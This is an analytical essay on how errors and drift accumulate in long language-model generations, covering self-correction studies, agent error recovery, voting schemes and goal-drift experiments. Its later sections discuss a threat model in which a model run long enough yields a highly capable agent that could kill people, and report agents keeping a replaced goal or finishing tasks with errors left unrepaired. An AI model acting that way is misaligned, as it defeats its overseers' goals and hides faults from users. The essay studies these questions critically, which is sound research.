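Reasoning models often write "wait" and check an answer they have already reached. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight open reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find every point where a solution reached an answer, then compared each answer with the next. More than 90 per cent of these checks confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one.

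The 2 per cent figure understates how often models correct their mistakes, because it includes reflections that follow a right answer and have nothing to correct. The effect on accuracy is more informative. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. For example, a model whose accuracy rises from 80 per cent on first answers to 82.5 per cent on final answers has corrected a net one in eight of its mistakes.

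Other studies found repair rates that were similar or lower. In *REIN* (2026), a model trained to reflect on its drafts and abstain when unsure repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0 per cent) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9 per cent). If these rates held over repeated rounds, the two-state chain predicts that the share of wrong answers would eventually fall from 23 per cent to about 7.5. They probably would not hold, because the mistakes left after each round are harder to fix. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that when models checked their work after giving an answer, DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five of its failures, all in formatting, while QwQ fixed none and spoiled three correct answers.

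These figures leave out corrections that a model makes before its first answer, and those corrections may provide most of the benefit. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions that contained either one or six candidate answers. Training on the longer solutions raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all the gain was in the first answers, and later reflection added only 0.3 points.

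*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looked for failures anywhere in a model's reasoning. When it detected none, models were right 96 to 99 per cent of the time. After a detected failure, thinking models reached the right answer 23 per cent of the time on a set of visual puzzles, two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models. On LogiQA2, a test of logic, the instruction-tuned models recovered more often.

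Researchers can also test recovery by inserting bad reasoning into a model's thinking. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, did this with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When asked whether a passage addressed the question, the models nearly always recognised reasoning about an unrelated problem, but they often continued that reasoning when the researchers put it at the start of the models' own thinking. In the worst case, accuracy fell 92 per cent below its normal level. After a short irrelevant passage, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

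In 29 of 30 reviewed failures, the largest model re-examined its reasoning at least once, but it checked the details of the wrong problem and never returned to the right one. Adding the words "But wait, let me think again" after wrong solutions, or after full-length solutions to a slightly different question, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points. Even then, accuracy reached only about half its normal level at best.

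The position of a bad passage seems to affect how often a model recovers from it. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted distracting passages at different points in the reasoning of several small models, and among five of them the average recovery rate ranged from 60.6 to 95.2 per cent. All five recovered least often when the distraction came at the very beginning, which is where it came in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Having some of its own reasoning before the distraction probably helps a model recover. OpenThinker3-1.5B had the highest recovery rate of the five but often looped in the tests by Pipis and colleagues, so a model that recovers well from inserted distractions can still get stuck in loops of its own.

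### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat their own errors differently from other people's. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is

1 − (success rate with its own error / success rate with the user's error)

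A model that corrects 80 per cent of the errors in users' messages but only 28 per cent of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65 per cent, because its correction rate is 65 per cent lower for its own text. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models without reasoning training. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference, since the models could correct the same errors when they came from the user.

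Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the collections he examined for ordinary fine-tuning, the typical example contains no words of correction such as "wait" or "however". In one collection of reasoning examples, the median is 170 such words per example. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples with corrections cut its blind spot by 76 per cent. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, cut the blind spot by 89 per cent on average. It raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 57 to 90 per cent, about the same as that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

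The blind spot may arise partly because models tend to stop generating before they can correct an error. In one of Tsui's examples, the model answers that 1 + 1 is 3 and then ends its turn. Adding "Wait" forces it to continue, which gives it a chance to correct the error whether or not it had already detected it. A model with a blind spot of zero corrects its own errors as often as a user's, but it may still rarely correct either.

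The headline figure comes from inserted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's errors, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. The models may be unable to recognise most of the rest, whatever their source. Reviewing a text in a fresh session, as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes, could therefore help with some errors, but it won't supply facts that the model doesn't know.

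### Recovering from actions

Agents face a harder task, because they may have to undo the effects of their actions as well as correct their text. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 situations in which an agent had just made a natural error, such as changing the settings of the wrong phone line, and had 12 models continue from them. Most of the models were continuing from another model's mistake. The best model recovered completely in 16 per cent of its runs without help and in 27 per cent with instructions for the repair.

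To count as recovering, the agent had to fix the error, finish the task and leave protected data intact. In tasks with a simulated user, it also had to tell the user about the error. The recovery rates include errors that could not be fixed. Of the 129 errors, the researchers demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that 15 were impossible to fix and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. The 15 impossible cases are the ones for which LeCun's premise holds exactly. Whenever the researchers could tell when one of these errors became impossible to fix, it was at the moment the agent acted.

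On one set of tasks, telling an agent that it had made a mistake, or even which action was wrong, hardly helped. For errors with a known fix, repair instructions raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs, but the agent recovered completely in only 37 of those runs. Some agents later undid their repairs. Finishing a task is a poor sign of recovery. In another set of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place.

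Reasoning training does not clearly improve recovery. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families when both were given faulty tools. The reasoning models noticed the faults less often, by 4 to 17 percentage points, though the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. They changed their next action about 10 percentage points more often but recovered no better.

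### Checks and votes

A program that tests each step can delete an error before it influences anything else. Suppose a model gets a share e of its steps wrong, and the program catches a share c of the wrong steps and never rejects a right one. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is then

e × (1 − c) / (1 − e × c)

If 1 per cent of steps introduce an error and the program corrects 90 per cent of those errors, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave an uncorrected error. The length at which half of all texts are free of uncorrected errors then rises from 69 steps to about 690. If the program corrects only half the errors, that length doubles to about 138 steps.

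Detecting an error doesn't guarantee that the model will correct it. In *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (2026), a checker compared a model's statements about pictures with an object detector's results and made the model backtrack when the two conflicted. Of 187 such cases in one test, 164 ended with the right answer. In 15 of the 23 failures, the model made an equivalent mistake again. The checker also missed errors, and about 7 per cent of the statements it accepted on simpler pictures were false.

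Many kinds of writing have no reliable check. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a biography is fair or a business plan is sound. *Cross-Context Review* summarises earlier research as showing that models can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse by trying.

When answers are short enough to compare, voting can replace a check. Suppose three independent attempts at a step each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The majority can fail only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of

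3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 per cent. A sequence of 1,000 steps is then correct throughout 74 per cent of the time, compared with 0.004 per cent without voting.

Voting helps less when attempts share errors. Suppose the error rate is still 1 per cent, but the model misreads 0.2 per cent of steps in the same way on every attempt. The vote then fails on about 0.22 per cent of steps, and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. Adding more votes cannot bring the failure rate below 0.2 per cent.

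### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined voting with very short contexts in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution went wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

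The system made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, for every move. Each call supplied only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, the chance of choosing the right answer is

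1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 99.9 per cent, roughly the level the researchers measured, a lead of two votes would give a 35 per cent chance of completing the puzzle, and a lead of three would give a 99.9 per cent chance. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need surprisingly little extra voting to be reliable. The researchers used a lead of three, and the system made no errors.

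They also took precautions against shared errors. The system discarded badly formatted replies and those longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in ten in replies longer than roughly 700 tokens. They wrote that a confused model could enter "a cycle of self-destruction", in which errors compound within a single reply. Without these rules, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Even with the rules, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

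The result shows that a system built on an autoregressive model does not have to fail at some modest length. But the task suited the method unusually well. The prompt contained the winning strategy, a short description captured everything relevant about the position, and each move had one right answer that software could compare exactly. An essay or a research project has no obvious equivalent of a single move. Even in this task, if a wrong position had won a vote, it would have carried over uncorrected into every later call.

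### Continuing from a summary

Where a task does not divide into such small steps, a model can restart periodically from a summary of its work. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) tested this on lists of 64 unrelated multiplications, which a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 worked through in order. In all but one condition, the software cut the text every 2,048 tokens and replaced it with at most 256 tokens.

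| What the model kept after each cut | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything (no cuts) | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| A summary by an untrained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A summary by a trained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| An exact statement of progress, plus the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

When no text was cut, fewer than 5 per cent of the last answers were right. No problem depended on an earlier one, so the model was not carrying a wrong number forward. Cutting both shortens the text and removes mistakes from it, so the experiment doesn't show whether length or mistakes lowered the accuracy. Some of the drop in accuracy came from problems that the model never reached, which were counted as wrong.

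Cao and Xie trained the summarising model without using any correct answers. They rewarded it according to how closely the solver's predictions after the summary matched its predictions after the full text. After training, 90 per cent of the summaries stated which problems were finished, compared with 52 per cent before training. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the method beat uninterrupted reasoning by 10 percentage points when the solver could write 128,000 tokens.

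This kind of training rewards a summary for keeping whatever influenced the solver's next steps, including false intermediate results. Restarting from the summary can therefore remove the influence of the earlier text's length and style but keep a false result.

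## The conjecture that agency compounds like error

Mikhail Samin conjectures that a model's pursuit of a goal may grow stronger as it generates text. The text could become more agentic in this way without containing any errors. Errors can also accumulate without making an agent more agentic. If a shopping agent misreads a price and bases its later searches on that price, its results get worse, but it pursues the purchase no harder than before.

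### Models as simulators of characters

Samin's argument builds on a view from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus on the website of the AI company Conjecture. The essay compares a language model to a law of physics, which determines how a scene develops but is not one of the objects in it. Likewise, the model is a rule for continuing text, and the rule produces the people in the text. A simulated smuggler can plan a route and bribe a guard even though developers trained the model only to predict tokens. The smuggler disappears if the story moves elsewhere.

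On this view, a model can write characters with any goal and any level of skill up to its own limit. A better predictor does not have to write more capable characters, because it must also predict incompetent people and things without goals, such as the weather. Prediction alone is therefore no reason to expect agents to come to dominate a text.

The simulator view treats the model's prediction as a mixture of what different characters would write:

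P(next token) = w₁ × P₁(next token) + w₂ × P₂(next token) + …

Here w₁ is the weight of the first character and P₁ is the probability that this character would write the token. When the software draws a token, the characters who were likely to write it gain weight and the others lose weight. The example of the careless writer used the same calculation with two characters.

### The Waluigi effect

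Cleo Nardo (2023) used this view in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* to argue that some changes of character are hard to reverse. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous double of the video game hero Luigi. Nardo claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the opposite. One reason is that texts often state a rule because somebody breaks it. Another is that reversing a few traits in a detailed description of a character is enough to describe the character's opposite.

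Nardo's argument about reversal starts with a chatbot that could be either a polite character or a rude one pretending to be polite. A single rude reply rules out the polite character, but a polite reply rules out neither because the rude character is also polite most of the time. So Nardo tentatively conjectured that a long conversation would end with the rude character in control. As evidence, Nardo cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, turned hostile and never became friendly again. But people had collected those conversations because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so they are weak evidence of how often it recovered.

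Commenters found a mistake in the argument. If the two characters start with equal weight and the rude one is rude in half of its replies, each polite reply doubles the odds in favour of the polite character. After five polite replies, the rude character's weight falls to about 3 per cent. Calculated from the start of the conversation, the chance that a rude reply ever comes never exceeds 50 per cent, however long the conversation lasts. If the model updates correctly, the probability that the rude character takes over can't exceed its starting weight.

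A limited memory changes this result. If the model can use only the last ten replies, the rude character's weight never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a rude reply comes after about 2,000 replies on average. If the character is rude from then on, the model's memory soon contains only rude replies, and it never returns to the polite character. With a memory of 30 replies, the first rude reply comes after about 2 billion replies on average. Nardo accepted that the change is not inevitable and added that the model could get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

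### Samin's argument

In his 2023 post *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it for long enough*, Samin considers a model with no reinforcement learning that a user has prompted to imitate helpful, well-meaning scientists. He suggests that if the model writes for long enough, characters that are more agentic might gain influence over the text until a single, highly capable agent controls it. He expects that this agent's goals would be unrelated to those of the original scientists and that it could kill people.

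Samin says he is not confident in these intuitions and does not know how realistic the threat is. Some researchers told him the process seemed plausible or likely.

Samin explains the process with a thought experiment. A character is in a room with a microphone about to record what people say. The louder a word is, the more likely it is to be the one that determines which worlds exist next. A character who understands this and has a goal will move towards the microphone or shout. Most characters won't, but over many rounds, characters like the one who does will become more common. He adds that nothing like this literally happens in a language model.

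A character in a text gains influence through what the model infers from the character's words. One of Samin's examples is a narrator who announces that the next two thousand pages will be an inner monologue. The announcement makes a change of scene less likely, so the narrator keeps control of the text. A character might do something similar by accident, and the model might then predict a character who does it on purpose.

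One reader summarised the idea as a model coming to use its most intelligent character to solve hard problems. Samin rejected this summary, saying that the model only continues the text and that a powerful agent results from this process rather than being a tool the model selects.

The argument seems to need seven premises:

1. The model represents many possible characters and gives each a weight.
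2. Every new token changes the weights.
3. Because the model is imperfect, the weights drift in a consistent direction.
4. Some traits lead the model to give more weight to characters with similar traits later in the text.
5. Those traits tend to go with agency and awareness of the situation.
6. The text does not deteriorate before the drift has had time to matter.
7. The model can represent characters more capable than the people whose writing it learned from.

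Karvonen's chess models support the first two premises, at least for one trait. The models represented the players' skill, and random moves lowered their estimate of it. It is less clear that a language model has a definite set of characters. Nardo points out that the same predictions can be split into characters in many ways. For example, a 50 per cent chance of a rude reply could come from one moody character or from an equal mixture of a polite one and a rude one. So the weight of "agentic characters" has a clear meaning only if researchers specify how to measure it, as Karvonen did for skill.

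### How fast a small advantage would grow

Samin does not estimate how strong the process would be, but its speed is easy to calculate once the advantage is given. Let s be the average proportional increase in a trait's odds with each token. After n tokens,

odds = starting odds × (1 + s)^n

If the trait starts at odds of one in a million, it reaches even odds after ln(1,000,000) / ln(1 + s) tokens.

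| Advantage per token | Tokens until even odds | Tokens until the trait has 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,390 | 1,850 |
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 18,400 |
| 0.01% | 138,000 | 184,000 |
| None | no expected gain | no expected gain |

With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, the trait would still have only about 2 per cent of the weight after 10,000 tokens, so most of the change would come late and quickly. The starting odds matter much less than the advantage. A trait that starts at one in a billion needs only 50 per cent more tokens.

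These figures assume that the odds rise smoothly, but tokens are also evidence about who is writing. As long as most of the weight belongs to characters without the trait, most of the text will look like theirs. Suppose that half of all tokens raise the trait's odds by 5.1 per cent and the other half lower them by 4.9 per cent. The average change is a gain of 0.1 per cent, but one rise and one fall together multiply the odds by 1.051 × 0.951 = 0.9995, so in a typical text the odds fall. After 13,800 tokens they would be about one in 31 million, and fewer than one text in a hundred would have reached even odds. The average odds across all texts rise only because the trait gains enormously in a few of them.

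A rare trait gains in a typical text only if its advantage is greater than about half the square of its usual change per token. If the usual change is 5 per cent, the advantage must exceed about 0.125 per cent. A trait that is easy to recognise in the text changes more with each token, so it needs a larger advantage than one that leaves few signs.

No published study seems to have measured such an advantage for agency. The table shows only that a small advantage would be enough in a long text.

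### Would the drift favour agency?

Samin concedes that the weights would not drift if the model predicted perfectly and the software sampled from its predictions. This is the martingale property again, so the conjecture depends entirely on the model's imperfections. Several tests found that real models violate this property, which makes drift possible but doesn't show its direction.

Samin expects agency because agents act to preserve their influence. A careless writer makes the model predict more carelessness by accident, whereas a character who understood how the text was produced could look for words that preserve its influence more effectively. Even if such a character began with very little weight, it might find an advantage that no other trait has.

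However, a trait doesn't need agency to reproduce itself in a text. A repeated phrase makes the next repetition more likely, and reasoning models fall into loops without any character planning them. If the process favours whatever reproduces itself best, it seems more likely to favour simple repetition than ambition. Human authors also often make ambitious villains overreach and fail, which is another problem for the conjecture. A model that has learned this pattern may predict a character's defeat just when the character is gaining control.

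The conjecture also needs characters to notice that the text is odd. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post that draws on the simulator view, claims that larger models often recognise that they are generating text, because generated text drifts away from the writing they trained on. Several commenters doubted this and asked for reproducible examples from models that nobody had steered. One commenter replied that they had seen the same thing but were not allowed to share the larger model's output. The claim therefore rests mainly on experience with models that others could not check.

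Even a model that identifies text as generated may not write a more capable character. In the discussion of janus's essay, one commenter described GPT-3 getting into a loop and then attributing the text to GPT-2, its weaker predecessor. GPT-3 would then probably write worse. The commenter was more worried about a future model that correctly identifies the text as its own and then tries to predict what a more advanced model would say.

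### Training, coherence and capability

A reader asked why training would not remove the drift. Samin answered that a model does not generate text during training, so nothing directly penalises a feedback loop. This is true of pretraining, which uses teacher forcing, but not of reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, which many current models also undergo.

Pretraining also doesn't reward a character for steering the text or for making later text easier to control. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls training on human text "consequence-blind" because the model's predictions don't affect what text comes next. Any steering must therefore be a side effect of something the model learned for another reason. The post adds that the text is only partly independent of the model's predictions when the training data include text written by language models.

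Reinforcement learning could change the result in either direction. A penalty for failed tasks should discourage characters who abandon the task, but only within the length of text that training covers. A reward for completing tasks can also make a model more persistent and better at planning. That increase in agency would come from changes to the model's parameters, not from accumulated text, so an agentic model is not by itself evidence for Samin's mechanism.

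Two of the conjecture's requirements are hard to meet together. Base models have the kind of training Samin describes, but Cao, Valiant and Liang found that their text becomes less predictable within about a thousand tokens, and sometimes incoherent. Current reasoning models can write for far longer, but developers have usually trained them on their own output. A base model with cautious sampling might meet both requirements, but the sampling could also remove the unusual tokens that would first reveal an unusual character.

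Samin himself questions whether the model can write characters more capable than people. It may lack the internal mechanisms to represent them. As the characters' words become less like human writing, the model may also treat the text as unrealistic, or their intelligence may rise and fall without the characters ever gaining control.

The Waluigi post contains another reason for doubt, although Nardo offers it for a different purpose. If a prompt says that Jane has an IQ of 9,000, that is good evidence that Jane is fictional, because nobody describes real people that way. Brilliant characters in bad fiction make foolish mistakes to move the plot along. A model that imitates such writing may therefore make Jane less reliable than a character the prompt simply calls smart.

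One commenter objected that the model's context window, the amount of text it can use at once, would limit what any character could do, and that a model that can't learn permanently from experience would keep repeating basic errors. Samin replied that later models might have much larger windows, and that a capable character could keep notes. The window's size also affects the arithmetic. If a trait's gains last only while the text that produced them stays in the window, a window of 8,000 tokens would cap the odds of a trait with a 0.1 per cent advantage at about 1 in 340, while a window of 128,000 tokens would impose no practical limit.

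Another commenter found the mechanism entirely plausible but mostly irrelevant, because people would deliberately give models goals and tools and run them as agents long before anyone ran a model long enough for agency to emerge by accident. The conjecture could still be true, but this makes it less important as a source of danger. By 2026, developers were routinely building such agents, so anyone looking for the effect has to separate it from the agency that people built in deliberately.

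### When copies of a model talk to each other

A conversation between two copies of a model is a useful test because no person interrupts the feedback. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that such conversations tended to end in what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to the summary in Ko and Geiping (2026), *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, the two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols in more than 90 per cent of the conversations, and their vocabulary shrank to very little. In automated tests where Claude had a specific task or role, it still reached this state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of cases.

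Ko and Geiping cite one explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tone. This is the kind of feedback Samin describes, but the trait that grew was positive tone rather than agency. By the end of a sample transcript in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, the speakers write little more than "Silence" and "Perfect stillness", and neither is pursuing a goal.

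Ko and Geiping looked for similar patterns in other models. They had copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning. Conversations by different models began close together and then moved towards separate regions. The pattern was similar whether the copies were assigned to argue for and against a proposal or given neutral roles, and repeated runs ended in comparable places.

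Ko and Geiping also calculated a separation score for each model. They took the average squared distance between the model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour, and divided it by the spread of the model's own final replies. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and the paper treats any score above one as a sign of separation. That threshold is too low because the average squared distance includes the spread of both groups. The score therefore can't fall below one, and it would be two for groups that overlapped completely and had the same spread. The repeated runs are better evidence that each model has its own end point.

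In the neutral discussions, each model's opinions settled at their own level on a five-point scale, with Grok 4.1 more supportive of the proposals and Claude Haiku slightly opposed. The models' opinions did not become steadily more extreme, and opinions do not measure agency in any case.

Another result comes closer to Samin's idea. An AI judge scored Claude Haiku at 0.331 for commenting on the conversation itself, far above the other models (Qwen 3.5 scored 0.116). Other models also made more of these comments when Ko and Geiping paired them with Haiku, so a trait related to situational awareness spread from one model's text to another's. But the scores are averages over whole conversations, so they don't show that the trait kept growing. A speaker can also comment on a conversation without trying to control it.

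In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested how a conversation affects a model's later behaviour. Each of six models exchanged 60 messages with itself, then responded to questionnaires and harmful requests, including requests for dangerous scientific information. Several reached the "spiritual bliss" state. The conversations increased the share of safe responses, and models in that state had the highest share. This doesn't prove that the models' values improved, because a model that is expressing gratitude may just be less likely to supply technical instructions. But if long self-conversation usually produced a dangerous agent, one would expect fewer safe responses.

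### Drift away from the assistant character

Developers train chatbots to write as a helpful assistant, and researchers call movement away from that character persona drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this drift in three open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families by finding the main direction in which the models' activations differ between roles, then tracking where a conversation lay along it.

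The models drifted most often in conversations about philosophy or therapy. Coding conversations generally stayed stable, and some writing conversations began further from the assistant and moved back towards it. If longer text made models more agentic in general, coding would be a natural place to see it, since the model works towards a clear goal over many steps. Drift in conversations about therapy might instead mean the model has become more emotional or more like a confidant.

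Much longer coding sessions can also produce drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) used recorded coding-agent sessions, including one with 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps. The researchers stopped the session 12 times and asked the model 25 test questions each time. An AI judge scored each answer from 0, if it had lost the assistant's manner, to 3, if it had fully kept it. Some of the 23 models hardly changed while others changed noticeably, with average drift ranging from −0.15 to +0.83 points.

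This result does not contradict the stability that *The Assistant Axis* found in coding, because the sessions differed in kind and the researchers measured the style of the answers instead of internal activations. A model that answers in clipped technical notes after a thousand turns of coding would score lower whether it had become more determined, less determined or merely terser. The researchers also restored the assistant's manner without restarting the session, so the change was reversible.

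### Agents that lose or inherit a goal

Goal drift is more directly related to agency, because it concerns what an agent pursues. *Technical Report* (Rauno Arike and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it in a simulated investment fund. The agent is told to maximise profit or to reduce emissions, and in some runs it must pursue one goal for a while before switching to the other. Many agents did not switch completely.

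To find out why, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message that repeated one token. The agents drifted little afterwards, so a large amount of intervening text was not enough to cause drift. Drift was higher when the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences. They conclude that agents continue the pattern in their context. In the second test, that pattern can't have been the agent's pursuit of the first goal, because its earlier trades had been removed.

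Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment task with newer models. They measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that work against it) / total money

Over 30 steps, simulated news and messages urged investing agents to abandon profit for the environment. An agent with 70 per cent of its money in the right stocks and 30 per cent in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.3. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but drift in all the newer models stayed at or near zero.

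The newer models did worse when they had to continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal. All the models continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so another run might have produced a different ranking.

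In a longer test that included a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably reached zero drift within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks. Like the wrong count in Serval's ledger, this is a failure to repair an earlier state, and it doesn't suggest a stronger drive to pursue the old goal.

Another experiment by Menon and colleagues is closer to the conjecture, because the agent was continuing its own text. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch and kept pursuing the old goal, which was still visible in the agent's earlier text. The thinking version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models generally adopted the new goal.

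However, the agents' pursuit of profit persisted without compounding. They did not pursue it more skilfully or by bolder means as the run went on. Simulated messages in the second phase also urged them towards profit, so their own history may not have been the only cause of the persistence. In a second setting, where agents ranked patients in a hospital queue, most models recovered well from inherited drift, so the effect depends on the task as well as the model.

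Lee's finding that one unusual tool call makes another more likely has a similar limitation, since an agent can make a series of unusual calls without having a new goal.

Reports of agents that break rules or exceed their instructions don't settle the question either, because the agent's training, its instructions or an obstacle in the task could cause such behaviour. To support Samin's mechanism, a study would have to show that the text an agent had already generated made it more agentic, and none of these studies tested that.

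### How to measure an advantage for agency

Researchers could look for the effect in a base model, which has not been trained on its own text. They could write two versions of the same story, one with a strongly goal-directed narrator and one with a passive narrator, and have the model continue each version many times. Judges who did not know which version they were reading could score how strongly the narrator pursued goals at different points. If a narrator's character merely persists, the difference between the versions should stay level or fade. If agency has an advantage, the difference should grow, and goal-directed characters should become more prominent in stories that begin with a mixture of both kinds.

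The same researchers would need human stories for comparison, because plots often become more purposeful towards the climax. They should also sample from the model's unchanged distribution, since a lower temperature alone could favour some characters.

An advantage as large as 0.1 per cent per token would be easy to detect. Goal-directed characters are common in fiction, so suppose they start with 10 per cent of the weight instead of one part in a million. If the odds rose smoothly, their share would reach 23 per cent after 1,000 tokens and 94 per cent after 5,000. Almost every long story would turn into an account of someone pursuing a goal. A much smaller advantage, or one limited to characters who know that a language model is writing them, would be far harder to detect.
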